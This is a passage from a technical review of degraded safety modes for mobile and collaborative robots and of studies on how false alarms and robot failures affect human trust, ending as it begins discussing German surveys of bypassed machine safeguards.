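The best size for a robot's protective field depends on how people move around the robot. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, point out that a large field lets the robot move fast, but people passing through it on their way elsewhere keep stopping the robot. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly unless it can brake harder. They mounted a camera over robot arms at two companies, recorded people's movements for several shifts, and replayed the recordings against each permitted field to count the stops it would have caused. The best field was the one that lost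 the least total time to stops and slow running.

Bajrami and colleagues' method shortened the safety distance in one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data, and two cells are too few to predict the gain elsewhere. They found no other companies willing to take part. The two that did were reluctant to change a safety design that had passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

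The same reluctance limits how a scanner can respond to uncertainty. Somebody has to validate every stored field before the robot uses it, so a designer who wants longer fields for dusty days must prepare and test them in advance. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218:2025 adds checksums and protection against unauthorised changes for safety settings. Similar protection on a warehouse robot would make it harder to bypass a scanner by quietly shrinking its field.

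### From a detected fault to a limit

Before a robot can slow down because of a fault, something has to detect the fault and work out what the robot can no longer do. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a proposed design from Amazon Robotics. It starts with a warehouse robot whose safety logic allows only normal running or an emergency stop. In one example, a laser scanner's signal slowly weakens from 35 to 18 decibels above the noise, and the robot's object recognition gets worse without setting off an alarm.

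Negri adds a supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. One part monitors the sensors, the delays and any drift away from the conditions in which engineers trained the software. A second part predicts where the current situation is heading. A third chooses among four graded responses. The design links particular losses to particular limits:

- If a sensor degrades or the surroundings no longer resemble the training data, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds.
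- If one type of sensor fails, the remaining type takes over the detection of people.
- If the position error exceeds 0.2 m, the robot resets its position estimate or slows down.

Amazon has not yet shown that a robot can meet these requirements. Negri's slides describe a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month trial with 120, both still to be scheduled. The two-second allowance is also generous, because a robot moving at 2 m/s, the top speed in the design, could travel up to 4 m before it reached the lower speed.

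*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) proposes a more general way to choose the limits. The designer writes each requirement in a formal language with adjustable numbers. When conditions worsen, the software looks for the smallest relaxation that lets the machine still meet the requirement. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water, the software might extend this to 15 seconds, which lets the vehicle descend more slowly.

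The method needs a model that predicts how the surroundings will respond to each action, and a warehouse full of people is hard to model. The designer also has to decide which requirements the robot may relax. A delivery deadline can move from three minutes to five, but the separation distance from a person should stay fixed.

### Handing control to a simpler program

Planning software may be too complicated to prove safe. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore pairs the complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary. Errors in the complicated controller then don't endanger anyone, as long as the switch happens in time.

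The handover has to happen while the simple program can still keep the machine safe. Suppose the simple program in the earlier example only brakes in a straight line, and needs 1.3 m to stop from full speed. If the decision module checks the free distance every tenth of a second, the robot covers 0.15 m between checks, so the module has to hand over once less than 1.45 m is free. A later handover may leave too little room to stop, and a much earlier one would cause needless halts.

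The separation protects against bad planning more than against bad sensing. If the decision module and the simple program both get the free distance from the same dusty scanner, an error in that distance affects both.

### Alarms with a chosen false-alarm rate

A monitor often produces a score for how unusual a reading is, and the designer must choose the score that triggers the degraded mode. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from past data. Suppose a site collects 999 readings from aisles known to be clear, sorts them by score, and sets the threshold at the 990th lowest. If the next reading from a clear aisle comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold and causing a false alarm.

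The method works for any scoring system, even a poor one, and doesn't require a theory of how dust behaves. But the 1% is an average over all the sets of readings the site might have collected. For any one set of 999 readings, the true rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The false alarm rate is also an average over places. If a tenth of the readings come from near a dusty door, a monitor could raise false alarms for 8.2% of those readings and 0.2% of the readings in clean aisles, and still average 1%. People who work by the door would see 41 times as many false alarms per reading as everyone else.

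It also matters whether the false-alarm rate applies to each reading or to a whole trip. A scanner that takes 30 readings a second, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, would raise a false alarm about every three seconds if the readings were independent. In practice, successive readings resemble each other, which violates the method's assumption. Designers can avoid both problems by scoring whole trips rather than single readings.

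The guarantee no longer holds when conditions shift. If the site collected its readings in summer and fog drifts through the loading door in November, the false-alarm rate could be anything, and every robot near the door is affected at once. Recalibrating on foggy days helps only if someone has collected enough readings of unobstructed aisles in fog.

The threshold in this example also does not guarantee any limit on the rate of missed hazards, because all 999 readings came from clear aisles. To limit the miss rate to 0.1% in the same way, testers would need readings from at least 999 real or staged hazards, also taken in the robot's working conditions.

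### Returning to normal

A robot that slows down when its position error exceeds 0.2 m and speeds up as soon as the error drops below that will switch back and forth when the error hovers around 0.2 m. Designers therefore make the condition for leaving a degraded mode stricter than the one for entering it. For example, the robot might have to keep its error below 0.1 m for ten seconds before it speeds up. The two-second wait that MiR and Omron require after a protective stop serves the same purpose, though a longer wait means more lost time.

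Better sensor data alone may not justify a return to normal speed. Negri lists a case in which the perception software's confidence level recovers and the robot moves off while a person is still 0.8 m away. Under his rules, a robot within 1 m of a person may not exceed 0.5 m/s, however good its data. He also treats it as a hazard when a robot misidentifies an object and stays halted with nobody nearby.

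According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218:2025 spells out several requirements on stops and restarts that the 2011 edition did not. One is a restart interlock, which prevents a robot from moving again until someone resets it. Another is monitored standstill, in which the safety system checks that a robot stays still. The motors can stay powered during this time, so the robot can resume quickly. The standard also adds functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance.

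Requiring a manual reset after every protective stop of a mobile robot would be safer if a scanner had lost sight of someone, but the attendant would have to deal with every stop.

### Measures for a whole fleet

One robot's readings may not show whether a weak signal comes from its scanner or from the air in front of it, but fleet software can compare readings across robots. If ten robots pass the same loading door in an hour and only one reports a weak signal, that robot probably needs cleaning, and the software can withdraw it from service. If eight of the ten report a weak signal, the cause is more likely at the door.

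In that case, the software can slow every robot in the affected zone or reroute them. Limiting a 30 m stretch to 1.16 m/s adds 6 seconds to each robot's trip. A detour that adds 100 m takes 67 seconds longer at full speed and puts more traffic in other aisles. Slowing down is the better choice unless the robots would keep stopping in the zone.

After a fleet halt, restarting every robot at once risks a traffic jam at each junction, and if the cause of the halt is still there, they will all stop again. A supervisor can restart a few robots first and, if they keep running, restart the rest one aisle at a time. Suppose 200 robots stand in 20 aisles, and it takes five minutes to check an aisle and restart its robots. The whole fleet would be running again in an hour and 40 minutes, compared with more than 13 hours if one attendant spent four minutes on each robot. Someone still has to check each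 aisle before restarting it, because people may have walked in among the stopped robots.

Central control adds its own weaknesses. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency-stop command and the robot doesn't detect the loss. His design requires robots to acknowledge safety commands within 10 milliseconds, and the supervisor resends a command up to three times if they don't. In another scenario, a system designed for 20 robots runs 50, and its delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 m/s, that adds about 0.3 m to the distance a robot travels before it starts to brake, so adding robots can make a protective field too short.

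### ILIAD's layered forklifts

ILIAD, a European research project that ran from 2017 to 2021, tested several of these ideas on self-driving forklifts and pallet trucks. *The ILIAD Safety Stack* (Molina, Mannucci and colleagues) describes five layers of protection.

| Layer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Safety scanner | Cuts motor power and brakes if anything comes within 0.4 m; slows or stops the truck if anything is in the area it will occupy in the next 2 seconds |
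| 2. Injury-based speed limit | Limits speed when a person is within 4 m, using data on how hard an impact the human body can take |
| 3. Awareness of the situation | Classifies how a person is passing, being overtaken or crossing, lowers speed as the risk rises, and asks for a new route after 15 seconds of high risk |
| 4. Signals to people | Projects an arrow on the floor to show where the truck is heading |
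| 5. Route planning | Uses a map of how people usually move through the building to avoid getting in their way |

For the map, a forklift recorded about 5,000 walking paths over four days. The software picked up unwritten local habits, such as people walking clockwise around one set of shelves.

The team tested a large forklift in a working food warehouse in Örebro, Sweden. The task was to drive a route of about 100 m five times with each of three combinations of layers.

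| Active layers | Runs completed | Median speed | Median scanner slowdowns or stops per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 4 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.21 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.22 m/s | 0.27 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 |

With only the scanner active, someone had to press the emergency button during one run. With layers 3 and 5 added, one run ended because the forklift was getting in the way of warehouse work, and another because it got stuck. The full combination did best, and the four workers who answered a questionnaire tended to prefer the forklift with its arrow switched on. But five runs is a small sample, and even with the full combination, the scanner intervened between 0 and 0.6 times per minute. The forklift's top speed was only 0.3 m/s, far below the 1.5 to 2 m/s at which Negri's robots normally travel.

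Layer 2 comes closest to a degraded mode for use near people, but the team left it out of the warehouse tests because nobody had certified it. In simulation, its speed limit cut the truck's average speed over its mission by about 20% and its median speed near people by at least half. Halving the truck's speed cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter, so the slowdown may be worthwhile. However, the simulator supplied the exact position of every pedestrian, so the result doesn't show how the speed limit performs when readings are uncertain. Layers 3 and 5 made no clear difference in the simulation.

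Each ILIAD test used a single vehicle, so the results don't show how the layers would work when many robots slow down or change routes together.

### Relying on a sensor that is in doubt

The main objection to degraded modes is that they depend on the sensing that has just become unreliable. A robot that slows down because its scanner window is dusty still needs that scanner to detect anyone in its path.

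Designers reply that lower speed helps even if the scanner misses someone. At 0.5 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, a robot has a ninth of the kinetic energy, and a person has three times as long to step aside. Designers also keep the ordinary protective stop active in degraded mode, as ILIAD did. They can limit uncertified components to issuing recommendations or requests for more caution. Bajrami and colleagues kept their camera out of the robot's safety circuit, so a camera error could produce a bad recommendation but could not directly disable a safeguard.

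When one type of sensor fails, another can do some of its work. Negri aims to detect at least 99% of hazards with the remaining sensors, which is oddly higher than his 98% target for all the sensors together. Suppose a robot misses 0.1% of hazards normally and 1% on its backup sensor. If it meets a tenth of its hazards while on the backup, its overall miss rate nearly doubles, to 0.19%. Limiting time on the backup would help, for example by letting the robot finish its trip and then sending it for repair.

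The reply is convincing when the size of the possible error is known. If a scanner may be wrong by half a metre, a larger Z and a lower speed can compensate. If the scanner may not detect a person at all, no value of Z is large enough, and the robot has to rely on an independent sensor, move so slowly that contact would do no harm, or stop. It also matters whether people nearby notice that the robot has changed modes.

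### Machines that cannot simply stop

These designs all stop the machine as a last resort, which works only if it is safe standing still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with something. A robot arm that loses power, for example, may sag or drop under its own weight. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218:2025 requires robot arms to hold a safe position during a power failure.

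Some loads limit how hard a robot can brake. If a tall stack of boxes would topple at the robot's normal deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the designer might halve the deceleration. The distance needed at 1.5 m/s then grows from 1.3 m to 2.05 m. If only 1.3 m is free, the robot has to travel at 1.14 m/s or less, even with perfect sensor readings.

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that accounts for the harm a household robot could do after it fails. The planner treats the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents as separate hazards. For each nearby person or thing, it multiplies the probability of harm if the robot fails by the severity of that harm. It then adds the results and weighs the total against the extra length of a detour. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone would hold it on the side away from that person.

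The method assumes that failures come without warning, so precautions must already be in place. That makes it useful against faults that no monitor detects. The work uses simulated robots, with faults such as a joint suddenly losing power. Someone still has to assign numbers to the hazards, such as how much more dangerous hot coffee is than iced water.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop

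A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. Its emergency stop must therefore run a program that brings it to a stable standing pose, its minimal risk condition. Whether the program succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict from moment to moment whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before it reached a position from which stopping would fail.

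They recorded a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, picking up an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it to another place and putting it down. They then recreated moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered the stopping program at each one. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled the moment unsafe. The network learned to predict these labels. The team then found the kinds of moments where the network made its largest errors, collected more examples of them, and trained it again.

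Most unsafe stops were collisions rather than falls caused by walking. The stopping program had no information about the surroundings, so the upper body hit something on its way to the standing pose while the legs stayed still. The predicted risk therefore rose sharply when the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

| Test and training method | Training examples | Safe moments identified correctly | Unsafe moments identified correctly |
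| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, targeted examples | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, evenly spaced examples | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, more evenly spaced examples | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, targeted examples | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, evenly spaced examples | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot, more evenly spaced examples | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

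In simulation, a network trained on examples from the difficult moments caught nearly as many unsafe moments as one trained on evenly spaced examples, with about 40% less data. Sun and colleagues also tested the network on five real-robot runs that were not used in training. It caught 94.1% of unsafe moments but wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones. They consider that caution desirable because a fall can destroy the robot, while a needless stop does much less harm.

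That may be true of a single stop, but a robot that halted at 30% of safe moments would rarely finish a task. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the network to the program that switches the robot into a stop, so they have not measured how many false stops it would cause.

The network's accuracy on unsafe moments also fell, from 88.8% to 74.7%, when the simulated floor had unusually high friction. On such a floor, hard braking can tip the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure missing from the training examples. Changes to the robot's motors and joints hardly affected the results.

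Sun and colleagues argue that the network can meet SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. They base this on a simulation in which one threshold caught 99.38% of unsafe moments but also flagged 38% of safe ones. The argument is weak because the figure for the real robot was 94.1%, and because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 2 also requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The percentage of moments classified correctly doesn't establish that the network meets this limit.

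By the paper's definition, the robot should stop whenever its predicted chance of a safe stop falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold should make it more cautious. In the reported results, however, a lower threshold makes it more cautious. Anyone who uses the method will have to find out which is right, because moving the threshold the wrong way would make the robot miss more of the moments when it cannot stop safely.

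## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and trust in automation

Designers can choose how cautious a robot is, but they can't control how people react to the false stops this causes. Psychologists have studied reactions to false alarms for decades, mostly with alarms on a computer screen and only occasionally with robots. Many looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones.

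### Misuse, disuse, compliance and reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means choosing whether to switch the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too heavily. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse means using automation too little or abandoning it. Abuse happens when designers automate a job, and managers install the result, without enough regard for how people will then perform. For example, a manager might buy 200 robots and leave one attendant to restart them all.

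Parasuraman and Riley call false alarms a common cause of disuse. They argue that designers often trade false alarms against missed hazards without considering the base rate of those hazards. They add that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

Researchers study how disuse might begin by looking at what people do from one alarm to the next. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define two such behaviors in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency not to act while there is no alert.

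The robot brakes by itself in a protective stop, so compliance matters only afterwards, when an attendant either checks the aisle before pressing Restart or presses it without looking. A worker shows reliance by turning her back on a moving robot because it has given no sign of a problem.

In theory, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are genuine, and reliance only on how often silence means safety. In the earlier worked example, 1 stop in 21 was for a person, and the robot failed to stop for a person only about once in a million events. An attendant who knew those figures would have reason to doubt each stop, but hardly any reason to watch a robot that kept moving. If people kept these two judgements separate, false stops would harm only their response to stops.

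### Matching the response to the alarm

In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are genuine gives poor results, although it seems reasonable. Suppose 75% of alarms are genuine and a person cannot tell which. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Matching is even worse when a missed hazard does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

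If 1 in 21 stops were genuine, an attendant with the same habit would check the aisle after about 5% of stops, and so would skip the check for about 20 of every 21 people who were in the robot's way. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were false this often.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two kinds of error directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, an early version of a paper published in 2007. They gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge and pressing a key when its value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds.

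Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds after some practice, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no help. For the other three groups, a synthetic voice announced failures with different degrees of accuracy:

- **The perfect aid** announced all 40 failures and nothing else.
- **The miss-prone aid** announced only 8 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms.
- **The false-alarm-prone aid** announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms.

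Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of 80 trials (60%). Dixon and colleagues told the students beforehand whether their aid was imperfect and, if so, which kind of error it would make.

| Group | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | Average response time to a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Miss-prone aid | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

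The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory. A value of zero means guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse on both measures than students with no aid. Students with the miss-prone aid did not differ reliably from those with no aid.

Response times with the two imperfect aids differed by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large gap. But this estimate comes from only 15 people, after Dixon and colleagues dropped one student who performed unusually poorly. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 2.5 standard deviations.

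Misses affected reliance but not compliance. When the miss-prone aid announced a failure, students reacted in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a genuine alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse on the joystick task while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure and so gave them no reason to look at the gauge then. Their joystick error was also higher than the miss-prone group's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

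An earlier experiment with simulated drone flights had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that frequent false alarms led pilots to look at the instruments the alarm was meant to monitor for them.

One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are easy to notice, while a person may discover a miss late or never. The difference would probably be greater in a warehouse, where nobody tells a worker that a robot has just failed to detect her. In the experiment, the students saw a red or green flash after every trial that showed whether they had answered correctly. Another explanation is that alarms interrupt people. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 spoken alarms and the miss-prone aid gave 8, so some of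 the harm may have come from the number of alarms.

Other results are less one-sided. In a later experiment with aids that were 55% to 100% reliable, false alarms mainly lowered compliance and misses mainly lowered reliance, but each kind of error lowered both. Müller (2025) points out in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that most of these studies used difficult detection tasks. She cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easily recognised misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally. False alarms may therefore do the most harm when it takes effort to find out that they are false.

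### The 70% figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled some 20 studies that compared an imperfect diagnostic aid with no aid, to find how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. The benefit rose roughly in a straight line with reliability, crossing zero at about 70%. Below that, people on average did better alone. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they relied on the aid more.

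The 70% figure doesn't transfer well to robots as a pass mark, because reliability in these studies generally means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no alarm. By that measure, the sensor in the earlier worked example is 98% reliable because it gives no alarm in nearly all the empty aisles, yet only 5% of its alarms are genuine. The false-alarm-prone aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment was only 60% reliable, but 56% of its alarms were genuine. A worker who sees mainly the stops would have much more reason to believe the 60% reliable aid.

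A single threshold also does not account for the kind of error an aid makes. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect aids were equally reliable, but only one clearly made students perform worse than they did with no aid.

The crossover marks the point where an aid stops improving performance, which is not necessarily where people stop using it. They may keep using a harmful aid or reject a helpful one. To study that choice, researchers need to let participants turn the automation off.

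### Switching a robot out of autonomous mode

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants drive a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. The workload was so high that participants needed the robot's autonomous mode to finish in time, but they could switch to a shared mode, in which they did more of the driving themselves. At places fixed in advance, the autonomous mode became less reliable and made wrong turns. After each one, a voice announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty.

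The drops in reliability changed participants' trust and when and how often they switched modes. But a regression analysis suggested that people tied their trust more to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone who steered badly might therefore trust the robot less for reasons that had little to do with the robot's performance.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to see what came just before each switch. They classified only 39 of 400 switches as responses to a warning. The timing of the failures also mattered.

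| When reliability dropped | Mode switches | Switches that followed a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 125 | 11 |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of their time in autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's errors from their own and settle for whichever mode is easier. The correlations are moderate and rest on a small number of switches, so this explanation is a guess. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into questionnaires, because a worker who says she distrusts a robot may go on using it if the alternative is more work.

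In a follow-up study, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked people about their trust during the run instead of only afterwards. They found that a questionnaire at the end does not capture the trust people lose through early failures. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's performance.

The follow-up also tested showing operators how confident the robot was. This feedback affected when they took control, independently of how much they trusted the robot. In her slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, who led the robotics side of the work in Massachusetts, reports that operators divided control better between themselves and the robot, but had a higher workload and switched modes more often. She recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. A project summary on the grants database Grantome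 differs in stating that status feedback can improve trust.

For someone who supervises a fleet, the workload that a confidence display adds may outweigh the benefit of better decisions about any one robot. An operator with one robot can watch the display, but an attendant with 200 would need the software to pick out the few in trouble.

### Robots that freeze or ask for help

Desai and colleagues' robot made wrong turns. More recent experiments have tested robots that stop moving, which is closer to a false stop.

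In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, viewers bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot) and measured how it changed after the first video.

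| What the robot did in the first video | Change if it then gave up | Change if it then succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | | +1.31 |

Freezing damaged trust more than putting the wrong object in the bin, which is a problem for designers who consider halting harmless. But the evidence for a difference between failure types is weak, because after correction for multiple tests it fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The thermos result is also odd because 42% of viewers thought the robot had done its job.

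The evidence that finishing the task matters is much stronger. Scores changed by an average of 2.76 points more when the robot eventually succeeded, and a success after a freeze did not differ significantly from a success without any failure. A robot that waits for dust to clear and then drives on resembles the arm that froze and recovered, while one that cancels its mission and waits for an attendant is more like the arm that did not finish.

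Trust also recovered quickly. After two more videos of successful runs, 95% of viewers bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those who had seen it give up in the first video still scored lower, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. Violette and colleagues doubt that trust would stay high if the robot kept failing, and none of their viewers saw more than one failure. The viewers also never had to wait for the robot before they could do their own work.

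Participants did have to wait in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026). At the University of Melbourne, 54 people, mostly students and staff, each solved six shape puzzles in turns with a robot. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. It then either said nothing, apologised and asked the person to make any needed correction, or explained the fault and made any needed correction itself.

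Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and did not clearly fall further after the second and third. The 36 people who experienced all three types of failure rated freezing the least severe. Some thought the robot was processing. Others found the freezing awkward and frustrating because they didn't know whether the robot was waiting for them.

Apologies and explanations raised trust after a misplaced piece or a failed grip, but made no reliable difference after a freeze. Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their discussion that acknowledging a freeze lowered people's ratings, but their statistical tests don't support that. It would be safer to conclude that apologizing for a short pause doesn't help.

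When the robot asked for help, some participants felt sympathetic and were glad to have clear instructions, while others thought it was handing over a job it should have done itself. On average, participants trusted a robot that asked for help about as much as one that corrected its own mistake. This is encouraging for remote assistance, but each participant heard only one such request.

The experiment also provides little evidence about robots that stop too often. Only six participants saw the robot freeze three times, and three freezes in half an hour of puzzles are few compared with twenty false stops in every shift. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Garcia and colleagues in which people lost more trust in a moving robot when it came too close to them than when it stopped abruptly. Making a robot less cautious to avoid false stops could therefore reduce trust overall.

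### When false alarms do not drive people away

Some studies have looked for a cry-wolf effect and not found one. In 2009, Wickens and a different group of colleagues analysed records of 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half the alerts were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but controllers showed no sign of ignoring genuine alerts or reacting to them more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

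This evidence deserves considerable weight because it comes from professionals at work rather than students in a laboratory. However, the centres differed in more than their false-alert rates, and even at the centre with the highest rate, far more than 1 in 21 alerts were genuine.

In 2016, Robinette and colleagues found that people trusted a robot too much. The robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although they could have left the way they had come in. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not take the safe way out even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

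A year earlier, two of the same researchers had found the opposite in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015). People chose in two rounds whether a robot should guide them, and a single failure in the first round significantly reduced their trust in the second. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) had already noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that operators often use automated aids too little and also often rely on them too much.

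How people react to false alarms may depend partly on how easily they can judge an alarm for themselves. Air traffic controllers have a radar display and years of practice, and they can understand why two aircraft passing fairly close together would trigger a false alert. The students in the study by Dixon and colleagues had to do mental arithmetic to check each alarm. Müller cites evidence that people distrust a detector more when it fails on images they find easy. By the same reasoning, workers may forgive a robot that stops for a cloud of dust they can see, but lose patience with one that stops in a clean aisle for no visible reason.

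The consequences of an error also affect trust. Müller showed participants sequences of images from railway lines, with red highlights on the people a simulated AI system had detected. She told participants that the system could only detect people, not judge danger. Even so, the position of people relative to the tracks affected participants' ratings more than any other factor. *A matter of consequences*, a study that took 154 people through an interactive story about a robot, found that errors harmed trust most when they came early and had severe results. A false stop may hardly register if it delays someone by a few seconds, but it might change how they see the robot if it makes them miss a lorry's departure.

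The third influence is effort. Robinette's participants were surrounded by smoke and could follow a decision the robot had already made, and Desai's drivers were too busy to steer themselves. In both cases, it was easier to keep relying on the robot, whereas with a false alarm it is usually easier to do nothing. According to the Grantome summary, people who knew less about what was happening around the robot also trusted it more, which fits the smoke-filled corridor in Robinette's experiment.

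If workers act to save effort, the same worker could both misuse and disuse a robot on one shift. She might walk in front of it without looking and press Restart without checking the aisle, because looking and checking both take effort. This explanation would reconcile many of the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

### Ignoring an alarm and disabling a safeguard

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment finished in under an hour, while a full-time worker who sees twenty false stops a shift would see a hundred in a week. This repetition could wear people down in ways a short session can't show, or they could get used to it. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention logistics professionals whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time, even though it kept making mistakes, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them.

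The participants also had little at stake. Dixon and colleagues paid $9 an hour plus a performance bonus, and Violette's viewers could lose at most $6. None of them had a supervisor asking why an order was late, or colleagues waiting behind a stopped robot. Production targets make every false stop more serious, so these experiments may understate how strongly workers react. But a missed hazard can injure someone at work, which it could not do in the experiments, so workers also have a reason to be more careful than students.

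The largest gap is between ignoring an alarm and bypassing a safeguard. Dixon's students could ignore the spoken alarm but couldn't switch it off. Desai's drivers could leave autonomous mode, but the experimenters allowed this, and the drivers could switch back at any time. A technician who shrinks a protective field usually breaks a rule, needs access to the settings, and decides in advance rather than in response to a single stop. Response times measured in a laboratory can't predict whether a technician will be more or less willing than the participants to risk being caught.

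Ignoring some alarms also leaves more protection than switching off the scanner. Someone who responds to a random quarter of alarms still responds to about 25 of every 100 genuine ones, and can become more careful after a near miss. A scanner that a technician has switched off protects no one in any of those 100 cases, including people who don't know it is off.

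## Surveys of bypassed safeguards on machines

German accident insurers have twice surveyed how often people bypass safeguards on machines. In the more recent survey, safety professionals estimated that more than a quarter of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The answers suggest that people bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work, but neither survey counted false stops as a separate reason.

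### The 2006 report on metalworking

Accident insurers for the German metalworking industry kept hearing of serious accidents on machines whose safeguards someone had disabled, but their statistics did not record bypass as a cause. Inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms they insured would have taken their staff years, so Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) used two questionnaires for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. HVBG, a federation of accident insurers that is now part of DGUV, published the report.

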